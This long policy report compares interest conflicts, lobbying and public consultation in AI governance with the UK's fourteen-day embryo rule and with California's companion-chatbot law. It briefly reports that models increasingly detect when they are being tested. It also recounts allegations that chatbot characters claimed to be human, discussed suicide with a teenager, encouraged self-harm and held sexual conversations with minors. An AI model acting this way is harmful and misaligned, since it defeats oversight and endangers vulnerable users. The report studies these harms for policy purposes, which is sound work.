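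**Beliefs about what AI will do.** The observer who puts the chance at 2% has nothing to gain or lose, but opposes the rule as strongly as the company does. Compensation would not change this person's mind, but evidence might if it raised the estimate above 12%, the point at which the rule becomes worth adopting. Todd's comparison of forecasts suggests that such differences are common.

These two sources of conflict can be hard to tell apart in a real debate, because people tend to believe what suits them. Chatham House advises policymakers to state their assumptions about AI openly and to ask whose interests each one serves. This is a useful check for bias, but a convenient assumption may still be true. The company in the example would like everyone to believe that the chance is 2%, and that estimate might be correct.

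People with different values can agree about a policy's likely effects and still disagree about whether to adopt it. Two parents might both accept that facial recognition would make a school slightly safer and would record every child's movements, yet disagree about whether the safety is worth the surveillance. More testing of the cameras would not settle their disagreement. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that appeals to the public interest conceal this kind of disagreement, since almost everyone supports fairness but people differ on what it requires.

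**Time horizons.** Suppose the harm of 100 would come in 30 years. Economists often discount a future loss, reducing it by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 5% a year, the harm counts as only 23 today, so halving a 20% chance of it is worth 2.3, less than the rule's cost of 6. At 1% a year, the harm counts as 74, and the rule is worth 7.4. An executive who must report results every quarter will probably prefer the higher rate, and someone who speaks for future generations will probably prefer the lower one.

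The UN panel notes that companies largely design the tests of their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. If the company in the example found from its own tests that the chance of harm was 20%, while everyone else believed it was 2%, publishing the results would win support for a rule that costs the company 5, so it would have a reason to keep quiet. If the tests showed 2% and the public feared 20%, the company would gladly publish them. But the public would have some reason to doubt the results, knowing that the company would have hidden bad ones. An independent tester could help in both cases.

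Disputes usually have several of these causes at once. A developer that opposes a testing requirement may expect to pay for the tests, doubt the danger, prefer a freer society, care most about the next two years, and know something the regulator does not. A concession on cost would then only partly satisfy it.

### Why small groups often outweigh large ones

In the example, the company has a stronger reason to fight the rule than any one member of the public has to defend it, even though the public gains 9 and the company loses only 5. Suppose each unit is worth $10 million. The company would lose $50 million, so it could sensibly spend almost that much to defeat the rule. The public would gain $90 million, but if 90 million people share this equally, each gains one dollar. For most of them, the time needed to read the bill would be worth more than that.

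Each person would have to give only 56 cents to match the company's $50 million. But somebody would have to find them all and collect the money, and the rule would protect them whether or not they had paid, so most would sensibly leave it to the others. Economists made this argument in the 1970s, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies it to AI. The expense and effort of organising and becoming informed keep a large, scattered public from matching the pressure of a well-funded industry. AI adds to the imbalance because it changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold so much of the money and computing power.

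People harmed by AI may not know it. A job applicant rejected by a faulty model sees only the rejection, and so cannot look for others in the same position. Cohen and Suzor note that a system's design can hide a failure that would otherwise give people a common cause. The problem is worse for anticipatory policy, because the people it is meant to protect have not been harmed yet.

Large groups sometimes organise. A trade union or consumer association already has staff and members, so it can take up AI more easily than a new group could form. Small groups can also oppose each other, as when open-weight developers resist a rule that frontier developers would tolerate. The public may then benefit from one industry group's arguments against another, but only on questions that divide the industry.

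### Evidence on lobbying, capture and consultation

Regulatory capture occurs when a rule or regulator is steered toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. It is difficult to prove because when an agency adopts a rule that companies like, the companies may have been right. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on how US agencies respond to written comments on proposed rules. Early studies found little sign that business had too much influence. Later studies with more data found that agencies do respond to comments, and that well-funded commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules.

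Agencies may also acknowledge a comment without acting on it. In Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, cited by Tran and colleagues, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to protect their rules in court. A company cited often in a final rule therefore may not have gotten anything it asked for.

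Tran and colleagues tested for information capture, a possible form of capture in AI policy in which companies gain control by supplying large amounts of technical material. They collected 2,664 comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from 10 federal agencies, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than those from other groups. Universities, civil society organisations and government bodies cited significantly more research and law. The results give little support to the idea that companies capture agencies through written comments alone.

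The word "alone" matters because the study did not cover private meetings or donations, and an agency may give more weight to a company's short letter than to a professor's long bibliography. The study also covers organised commenters better than the general public. Tran and colleagues excluded submissions shorter than two pages, reasoning that these seldom contain much substance. This removed 10,452 comments, 80% of them written by individuals.

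Companies can also influence policy before anyone drafts a rule, by shaping lawmakers' views of what AI is and what the public wants from it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 for this influence. Only 21 people testified, over 15 hours, so the choice of witnesses mattered a lot.

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, studied who takes part when governments open AI consultations to everyone. They compared an Australian consultation on responsible AI, a US one on open-weight models and a Colombian one on a plan for ethical AI, and sorted respondents by how they described themselves.

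| Respondents | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 161 (36%) | 241 (74%) | 1 (1%) |
| Firms and business associations | 136 (30%) | 39 (12%) | 18 (25%) |
| Universities and research bodies | 66 (15%) | 25 (8%) | 42 (58%) |
| Non-profit organisations | 65 (15%) | 17 (5%) | 3 (4%) |
| Government and other | 19 (4%) | 4 (1%) | 9 (12%) |
| Total | 447 | 326 | 73 |

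Australia received 510 submissions but published only 447. The Colombian form sorted people by the sector they worked in, which probably explains why it recorded only one respondent as an individual. In each country, far fewer than one person in a thousand replied. Businesses outnumbered non-profits by about two to one in Australia and the United States, and by six to one in Colombia. The US total includes many more individuals, but they were not a representative sample of the American public, since they had chosen to write about open-weight models and the anonymous ones strongly favoured open-source AI.

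Aaronson and Moreno found that none of the governments had publicised its consultation widely, and that officials did not appear responsive to what they heard. A head count suggests that a government that relies on volunteers will hear mainly from people who already follow policy, though it cannot show whose arguments persuaded anyone.

Polls reach people who would never answer a consultation. Aaronson and Moreno cite a 2023 survey by the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto, which questioned 24,000 people in 21 countries. Respondents preferred that the companies developing AI regulate it, but only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. People may want companies to do the work because companies know the systems best, but want someone else to check it. The survey is three years old, and many more people have used AI since.

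### The case for multistakeholder processes

If consultations mostly attract insiders, a government might instead use a multistakeholder process, as the EU did for its code of practice on general-purpose models. This brings together people who know different things. A developer knows what its next model can probably do, a nurse knows how a hospital would use it, and a campaigner may have met people harmed by AI. Participants can also catch mistakes in a draft before it becomes law, and may be more willing to follow a rule they helped write.

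Multistakeholder processes have worked well for narrow technical questions. The Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* (2021) cites the task force that sets technical standards for the internet. Engineers from rival companies can all want two computers to exchange data reliably, but participants in a debate on AI and human rights may have no such shared goal. A multistakeholder process can uncover information and sometimes bring beliefs closer together. It is less able to resolve disagreements about values, and it can settle who pays only if the participants have something to trade.

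Critics object that the participants have very unequal resources. The Carnegie Council counted around 600 sets of non-binding rules for technology in 2021, and just deciding which to work on could be a full-time job. A large company can send a different specialist to each meeting, while a small charity may have one person for all of them. Money can also narrow the range of opinion less visibly, because charities and officials may be slow to contradict a company that pays for them to attend.

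Organisers can pay for travel, translation and people's time, preferably from a fund that no participant controls. Smaller groups can also pool their staff and share what they learn. These remedies are expensive. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, describes a project in Malawi in which community councils oversee a crisis-reporting system. Governance there costs more than a typical AI development budget. The essay defends the expense as insurance against a community refusing to use a system it had no part in governing.

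Inclusion may be only token, because an organiser can invite one person from each category and still hear only from Western governments, the biggest technology companies and international charities with offices in capital cities. The label "non-state stakeholder" makes this easier. The Global South Alliance of civil society groups objects that it puts charities in the same category as actors with far more power and access (GSA, 2026). Organisers can set targets for regions and types of organisation and choose some participants by lot, which also reaches people whom no organisation represents. But nobody can list everyone a general-purpose model will affect, because its uses are still changing. Organisers of anticipatory policy therefore have to invite new people as the effects become clearer, much as regulators revisit rules under adaptive regulation.

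Another complaint is that participants have no authority over the result. In 1969 the urban planner Sherry Arnstein described a "ladder" of citizen participation that ran from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Arnstein put consultation on the middle rungs and called those rungs tokenism. The OECD essay cites a review of 80 projects that invited people to help shape AI systems. The vast majority of the projects consulted particular communities on narrow details and gave them no real power to decide.

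AI companies have run such exercises themselves. Anthropic, for instance, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for its model Claude. In *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, DemocracyNext regards these experiments as useful building blocks but points out that the companies choose the questions and need not follow the answers.

Participants in a consultation should not necessarily have the final say, because nobody elected the charities and companies taking part, and a binding vote for them would take power from a legislature that voters can remove. The complaint that participants lack power is therefore stronger against a company that consults people about its own products than against a parliament. A parliament can answer much of this complaint by stating at the start how much influence participants will have and explaining afterwards which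 proposals it rejected and why.

Cohen and Suzor propose another remedy, which is to let people challenge a decision after it is made. For this to work, people must be able to organise and get information from independent sources, and power must be divided within the institution that decides. Someone excluded from the decision could then object through a court, an ombudsman or an audit. A right of challenge also suits people who never reach agreement, because they can be heard without pretending to agree.

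### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

Countries that build no frontier models have a particularly weak position in these debates because the companies they would like to influence, and the governments that regulate those companies, are abroad. The UN panel, citing the UN's trade and development body, reports that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

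In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies open to all member states, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Their founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), excludes military AI from the work of both. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The panel summarises research once a year and may not prescribe policy. The dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days at which governments and other stakeholders discuss AI.

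Governments disagreed about how independent the UN's AI panel should be. Developing countries wanted governments to give it some guidance and to have more say in nominating experts, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Richer countries strongly opposed any such influence. Political guidance could distort the science, but a country with no AI companies and few AI researchers may have no way to be heard except through its government.

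The resolution allows at most two panel members of the same nationality or affiliation and requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The UN chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. They come from 37 countries, and eight are from African countries. Institutions in the United States and China produced 94 of the world's 107 notable AI models in 2025, but the two countries have only four of the panel's seats. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and the journalist Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

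The General Assembly appointed the AI panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States requested the recorded vote and, with Paraguay, voted against the appointments, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the US representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member's links with state institutions. Uruguay, speaking for the main group of developing countries and China, regretted that the matter had gone to a vote.

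The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months later. The report made no recommendations because the co-chairs thought they would politicise its evidence. Tucker and colleagues criticise the panel for naming its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without saying how much each gave, and for publishing no declarations of its members' interests. They also say the report presents a consensus where 40 experts must have disagreed, and relies on developers' evidence while warning about developers testing their own systems. They stress that none of this proves capture. But the panel has no power to make rules, so its influence depends on being believed. Fuller disclosure would have few drawbacks and could help it a good deal.

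The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* says more than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions in the six months before the event. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first.

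Each group also used its submission to promote its own concerns. Respondents could choose up to four of seven themes as priorities. CCIA (2026), an association of technology companies, chose safety, capacity-building, the wider implications of AI, and interoperability, which would help companies comply with several countries' rules at once. It did not choose human rights, transparency or open models, although it proposed discussing the first two under safety. The South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress.

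The meeting's main product was a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement:

- AI could do much for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI, and closing them will take sustained investment.
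- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The list reflects the developing countries' main demand, which they might not have won in a smaller forum. But it commits nobody to pay for anything, and few governments would have objected to any item on it. The civil society coalitions welcomed the meeting as a start, but said that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and that there were few chances to talk directly with governments. They asked the UN to help participants from the global South get visas. Under the founding resolution, travel support for people from developing countries depends on voluntary donations.

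Countries outside the frontier have thus gained a shared account of the evidence and some influence over the agenda, but no power over developers. The panel cannot set or enforce rules, and neither body could have restored the models that the United States suspended for 18 days in June. More powerful governments and companies also meet elsewhere. Three weeks before the Geneva Dialogue, leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies had lunch in France with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. No Western countries and few African ones joined.

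The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The co-chairs must also hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The General Assembly has not yet decided whether to continue the Dialogues after that.

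## The fourteen-day limit on embryo research

Multistakeholder processes are least able to settle disagreements about values. Britain had a bitter disagreement of this kind in the early 1980s, over research on human embryos. Louise Brown, born in July 1978, was the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. IVF helped infertile couples, but it also let scientists create human embryos and study them in the laboratory. In July 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider "recent and potential developments" and recommend safeguards.

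In 1984 the committee recommended that nobody should keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than fourteen days after fertilisation. The committee was responding to IVF, which already worked, but this limit applied to something laboratories could not yet do. Most laboratory embryos at the time survived for less than a week. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and no laboratory came close to it until 2016.

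### The committee and its evidence

The committee's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (Department of Health & Social Security, 1984) is usually known as the Warnock report. The 16 members included six doctors, three lawyers, two social workers and a professor of theology. Only one, Anne McLaren, specialised in how embryos develop. The committee took evidence from medical bodies, churches, the Chief Rabbi, anti-abortion groups and an association for childless people, and received 695 letters and submissions from the public. It regretted hearing from too few minority groups. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* criticises the committee for never publishing this evidence or showing how it influenced the recommendations.

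The letters were overwhelmingly hostile. The sociologist Sarah Franklin used the committee's declassified files for *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (2019), which describes a tally that members received in November 1983. Eight letters supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objected to experiments on embryos. The tally covered only people who chose to write, so it could not show what most people thought, but it did show how much opposition any permissive law would meet.

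Opponents of embryo research wanted a ban. Many argued that an embryo's potential for human life gave it the same status as a child, and that nobody may experiment on a child who cannot consent. They accepted that a ban would slow work on infertility and inherited disease. Some campaigners also hoped to use the issue to overturn the 1967 Abortion Act. Scientists and doctors wanted the research to continue, and most medical bodies were willing to accept a time limit, though they disagreed about how long it should be.

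| Proposed limit | What happens in the embryo | Who favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| About day 6 | It begins to implant in the womb | Some groups that gave evidence |
| Days 11 to 13 | Implantation ends | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| Day 14 | The first structure of the future body is about to form | British Medical Association |
| Day 17 | Early neural development begins | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
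| Days 22 to 23, less a few days for safety | The neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, begins to close | Some people who thought that only the capacity for pain mattered |

### Why the committee chose a number

The committee declined to say when life or personhood begins. Its members thought any answer would mix facts with moral judgements, so they asked how people ought to treat an embryo. This let them agree that embryos deserved some legal protection without agreeing on why.

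The biological argument for fourteen days was based on the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears on about the fourteenth or fifteenth day. Until then an embryo can split into identical twins, so the streak marks the start of an individual's development. But the committee conceded that development is continuous and that no single stage matters more than the rest. It wanted a precise limit largely to calm public anxiety.

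In an essay for the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, Warnock (2017) explained why the limit was a number of days rather than a stage of development. Under a stage-based limit, a scientist accused of keeping an embryo too long could have argued that the embryo was developing slowly, and each case would have needed an expert investigation. "But everyone can count up to 14," Warnock wrote, and an inspector can check the records. Warnock accepted that the number was partly arbitrary, since it might have been slightly different.

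Officials also considered future advances in the technology, and a briefing paper that Franklin found in the files warned that a breakthrough could overturn any limit based on how long embryos could survive at the time. The primitive streak gave the committee a reason that would still apply once scientists could keep embryos alive beyond the limit. The committee's secretary, Jenny Croft, nevertheless recalled the justification as "a bit tortuous", because there was no real point at which an embryo became special.

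The compromise restricted scientists very little in 1984, since they could not yet keep embryos alive past fourteen days. Opponents of research did not get the ban they wanted, but they gained a criminal offence for breaking the limit and legal recognition that embryos had a special status. Three committee members dissented because they wanted no experiments at all, and four more would have allowed research only on "spare" embryos left over from treatment. The three who wanted a ban warned that people were already asking for more than fourteen days.

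### What the licensing authority added

The committee considered a licensing authority its most urgent recommendation, because its other recommendations would have no practical effect without one. It wanted the authority to be independent of government and research institutions, with a chair who was neither a doctor nor a scientist. Researchers would have to explain why a project needed human embryos, how many it would use and how long it would keep them. Inspectors would check their records, and the authority would report to Parliament every year.

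The authority could also deal with questions that the committee had not foreseen. Its guidance on unacceptable research would change with scientific knowledge and public attitudes. The committee thus combined a fixed limit, which only Parliament could change, with flexible regulation of research within that limit.

Parliament passed the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* after six years of campaigning. Under the Act, nobody may create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence, and no licence can authorise keeping one after the primitive streak appears. Parliament therefore wrote a developmental stage into the law, but the Act also treats the streak as having appeared by the end of the fourteenth day at the latest, so a prosecutor only has to count the days.

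The Act created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)* describes as the first body of its kind in the world. Over the following decades the HFEA approved several controversial techniques after public consultation, including testing embryos to find a tissue match for a sick sibling. Franklin cites two political scientists who found that such innovations went ahead much more smoothly in Britain than in Germany or the United States.

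### After laboratories reached the limit

Some people doubted the limit would ever matter. James Le Fanu, a critic of Warnock, called the distinction "valueless", arguing that nobody would ever be able to grow an embryo beyond fourteen days. According to Warnock, the record before 2016 was nine days, and most laboratory embryos had lived only three to five.

In 2016 a team in the United States and another in the United Kingdom grew embryos for up to fourteen days. According to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*, both stopped by day fourteen or when the primitive streak formed. The Act required the British team to stop, while the American team was following an international norm that a US government board had first proposed in 1979.

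The experiments led to calls for a longer limit, but Warnock opposed an immediate change, arguing that researchers should first make full use of the days they had just gained. Warnock admitted that this caution had "everything to do with politics". Opponents had always predicted that scientists would ignore or stretch the limit, and they could now say that it had lasted only because nobody had been able to break it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, held a workshop on the question. The Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views* reports that the Council found no particular reason to expect rapid progress from longer experiments, and that Parliament would probably want a clearer scientific case.

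Scientists call the period from day 14 to day 28 a "black box" because they cannot legally grow embryos through it and seldom obtain tissue from pregnancies that end so early. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed the limit in its guidelines, although these do not override national law. In 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*.

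In 2024, the HFEA itself proposed considering applications case by case, up to a maximum of 28 days. As the Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* explains, Parliament would have to remove or alter the reference to the primitive streak as well as changing the number of days. Otherwise, scientists would still have to stop when the streak appeared, at about day 15.

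On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended a statutory upper limit of 30 days, which would give researchers more time to study how the neural tube closes. Anyone who wanted to go beyond day 14 would also have to justify a limit shorter than 30 days for their project, and the HFEA would enforce that limit as a licence condition. This would keep a maximum counted in days, which Warnock valued, and make the rule more adaptive below it.

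The council's working group spent 18 months on the review and consulted 110 members of the public, according to Xu Yue (2026), in *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天*. The group considered options ranging from a total ban on embryo research to no statutory limit. A limit of 56 days, by which time most of the major organs have formed, had less public support. The stem-cell biologist Robin Lovell-Badge told reporters that an embryo at 30 days is far from being able to feel pain. The bioethicist Ben Hurlbut replied that useful discoveries do not by themselves justify removing an ethical boundary. The Christian Institute, a campaign group, called the 30-day proposal a "moral outrage". The legal limit is still 14 days, and it is unclear whether Parliament will act.

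### Embryo-like structures made from stem cells

Scientists can now also make structures that resemble early embryos from stem cells, without using an egg or sperm. These structures challenge the legal definition of an embryo more than the time limit. The amended *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* defines an embryo as "a live human embryo" and includes an egg in the process of fertilisation, but it sets no threshold for how closely a structure must resemble an embryo to count as one. The original fourteen-day count cannot be applied to these structures either, because it began on the day egg and sperm were mixed.

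The closer an embryo model comes to a real embryo, the more scientists can learn from it, but the harder it becomes to explain why the limit should not apply. Paz warns that AI companies may redesign products to escape a legal category, and embryo models may similarly fall outside the limit, even if no scientist builds one for that purpose. The committee had foreseen that embryos might survive longer, but had not planned for scientists making something like an embryo without fertilisation.

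Sarah Devaney, who chaired the Nuffield working group, has praised the Act as responsible regulation that amendments have kept up to date. But in a talk summarised in Science in Parliament's *PSC Disc Meeting 18th May 2026* (2026), she listed embryo models among the Act's current difficulties.

### The precedent in AI policy

Several people have proposed Warnock's committee as a model for AI. Verity Harding (2024), who was the first global head of public policy at the AI company DeepMind, draws on the space race, IVF and the internet to argue that society should take an active part in shaping AI. She credits the committee with giving scientists and investors legal and moral clarity, and on her account regulation helped the British life sciences industry grow. The comparison with Germany and the United States is consistent with that, but it cannot separate the effect of the fourteen-day limit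 from the effects of the HFEA, public funding or British politics.

British legislators have made similar appeals. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), Baroness Harding of Winscombe (not Verity Harding) said that Warnock's committee had settled public opinion on what scientists ought to do. Later that month, another member asked the government for a similar commission on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The minister answered by pointing to the work of the government's AI Security Institute, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026).

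The committee found a rule that people could accept while they continued to disagree. It would be too strong to say that it settled the debate, since there were seven dissents, legislation took six years, and opposition continues today. Such a rule may be a more useful precedent for AI than a settled debate would be, because agreement on AI is also unlikely.

### How far the comparison holds

**Speed of change.** When the committee proposed the limit in 1984, it was about three times as long as most embryos survived in the laboratory, and laboratories took 32 years to reach it. If legislators set a limit at three times the length of the tasks AI models can now complete, models would reach it in about six months if METR's latest trend continued. Day fourteen also marks the same stage of embryo development in 2026 as it did in 1984. AI has no equally stable measure. Training compute can be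 counted, as days can, but the same amount produces more capable models as training methods improve.

Embryo research requires donated eggs or embryos, trained staff and a laboratory, so few enough people do it that a regulator can license them all. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, so a regulator could license them too, but it could not license everyone who downloads an open-weight model.

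**Commercial pressure.** IVF became a multi-billion-dollar industry, but the limit hardly affected it because clinics transfer or freeze embryos well before day fourteen. The limit affected researchers most, though even they lost almost nothing for three decades. A limit on AI capabilities would restrict the product that companies are selling and immediately hurt their investors. The committee's bargain would be easier to repeat for a capability that no company yet plans to sell.

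The fourteen-day limit is easy to inspect because an HFEA inspector can compare the date of fertilisation with the date on which the laboratory destroyed the embryo. An inspector of AI models would have to find out what a model can do, and models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. AI duties that leave a dated record, such as reporting an incident within three days, come closest to being as simple to inspect as the embryo rule.

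**International competition.** The committee made recommendations for Britain alone and thought that countries should form their own views before seeking a common approach. Franklin counts more than a dozen countries that then adopted the fourteen-day limit, including India and China. Competition became a prominent argument only after the limit began to constrain research. The Nuffield Council's director, Danielle Hamm, has since warned that Britain risks "falling behind" (Progress Educational Trust, *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations*). AI developers and governments already make the competition argument about limits that nobody has reached.

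Competition also matters more for AI because its harms can cross borders. Opponents of embryo research objected to the experiments themselves, so a British limit kept experiments they considered wrong from happening in Britain, whatever laboratories did elsewhere. But a British limit on dangerous AI models would not protect a British hospital from a model trained in another country.

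## Companion chatbots and minors, where rules followed harm

Millions of people were using companion chatbots before any US state passed a law about them, whereas Parliament limited embryo research 26 years before any laboratory could reach the limit. A companion chatbot is an AI system that people talk to as they might to a friend, partner or therapist, in a relationship that can last weeks or months. On Character.AI, one of the best known, users chat with "characters" that imitate fictional people, celebrities or professionals.

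### From the first warnings to the first duties

There were warnings before Character.AI existed, according to a lawsuit that Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, later brought. In 2021, two Google engineers asked to release a conversational model to the public. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some of its employees worried that people would read too much meaning into the model's words. The engineers left, founded Character Technologies and opened Character.AI to the public about a year later. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a May ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, recounts these allegations. The judge had to treat them as true at that stage, and no trial has tested them.

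In March 2023 the press reported that a Belgian man had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot on another service. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 at age 14, after using Character.AI for ten months. Most people first heard of his death that October, when Garcia sued. In December, a second family alleged that a chatbot had encouraged their 17-year-old son to harm himself.

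| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Press reports of the Belgian man's death |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies, its founders and Google |
| May 2025 | A federal judge lets most of Garcia's claims go ahead |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry into seven companies, and Garcia testifies in the Senate |
| October 2025 | California enacts Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), and two US senators introduce a bill to bar minors from AI companions |
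| November 2025 | New York's law on AI companions takes effect, and Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect, and Character.AI and Google agree to settle Garcia's case and four others |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI over ChatGPT |
| October 2026 | Character Technologies files for bankruptcy, and eight more states sue OpenAI |
| July 2027 | Companies' first annual reports under SB 243 fall due |

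California's duties began on 1 January 2026, 33 months after the first publicised death and 14 months after the first publicised death of a child. New York's shorter law, which imposed the first binding duty aimed at these products, had taken effect eight weeks earlier, 31 months after the first publicised death and 12 months after the Florida lawsuit. By then, federal bodies had asked questions and drafted bills but had not given companies any new duties towards their users.

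### What people wanted from the rules

The bereaved families wanted compensation and safer products. Garcia asked for a court order that would change how the chatbots worked. Her lawyer Meetali Jain, quoted in the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, described the case as holding companies accountable for "marketing a defective product".

Child-safety groups wanted rules that covered every company, whether or not anyone had sued it. Paediatricians, child psychiatrists and campaigners supported SB 243. One campaign group, the Transparency Coalition.AI, wanted less addictive chatbots, frequent reminders that the user was talking to a machine, and a procedure for users who mentioned harming themselves.

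TechNet and other trade associations opposed the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025) sets out their objections to an early draft. They thought the definition of a companion chatbot was so broad that it covered general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, which they considered much less likely to deceive anyone. They called the audits and reports costly, and wanted the state's attorney general, rather than private individuals, to enforce the law.

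The lawsuits worried free-speech advocates. Character Technologies had argued that the US First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected its chatbots' words and its users' right to receive them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* notes that many court decisions support this argument, including dismissals of suits that blamed media companies for a minor's suicide.

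Users had the least say. The committee's list of supporters and opponents includes no group representing companion chatbot users, although Character.AI alone had more than 20 million users. In research the committee cites, about 12% of users had turned to a companion chatbot because of loneliness and 14% to discuss personal or mental health problems. Adults who found comfort in one might have wanted privacy and no interruptions. Teenagers might have wanted protection without losing the product, but Character.AI removed open-ended chat for all of them.

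### The bargain behind SB 243

The California Legislature acted after the lawsuits, so it could write duties that addressed specific complaints. The table compares allegations from the early cases with its *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025).

| Allegation | Duty in SB 243 |
|---|---|
| Characters insisted that they were real people | A clear notice that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person would be misled, and in every case for a user the company knows is a minor |
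| A child discussed suicidal thoughts with a character | A published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referral to a crisis service |
| A child became dependent on the app | For known minors, a reminder to take a break at least every three hours |
| Characters had sexual conversations with a child | For known minors, reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling the minor to engage in such conduct |
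| The app did not check users' ages | No age check, only a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors |

Some of the duties are narrower than the complaints that led to them. Garcia objected to sexual role-play in text, but the duty on sexual content covers images and direct suggestions, so much written role-play may fall outside it. A company that never asks users their age may also avoid the duties towards users it knows are minors.

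The July 2025 draft was stronger. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps against designs that encourage people to use a chatbot more, such as rewards at unpredictable intervals. It would also have required a reminder every three hours for all users and regular independent audits. The committee said the audits would ensure that companies "aren't grading their own homework".

The final law omits the audits and the rule on engagement. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) records that amendments on 4 September replaced the audits with self-reporting, limited the three-hour reminders to known minors, and exempted smart speakers and some chatbots in video games. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group that had backed the bill, withdrew its support and warned that the law would give parents "a false sense of protection".

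The trade associations did not get everything they wanted either. General-purpose chatbots can still fall under the law, and anyone injured by a violation may sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. TechNet had warned that a glitch that delayed a reminder could expose a company to lawsuits. That seems exaggerated, because a person has to show that the violation injured them.

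### What the legislature gained and lost by waiting

SB 243's author could point to a child who had died, and Garcia could describe her son to the Senate. This probably helped the bill attract support from both parties. An earlier version had passed the state senate 28 to 5. The lawsuits had also shown which features to examine, such as characters that claimed to be therapists.

Waiting also helped legislators set the bill's scope. In 2023 a legislature might have regulated only products sold as companions. By mid-2025 the committee had evidence that people were forming intense attachments to ChatGPT, and used that evidence to reject the trade associations' request to exclude general-purpose chatbots. In August 2025, before the final vote, the press reported the suicide of a California teenager who had confided in ChatGPT.

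California had already passed a law in 2018 that forbids people to use a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The trade associations cited this law as a reason not to require new disclosures. But it can miss harms its drafters did not have in mind, such as a character telling a lonely teenager it is human without trying to sell anything or influence a vote.

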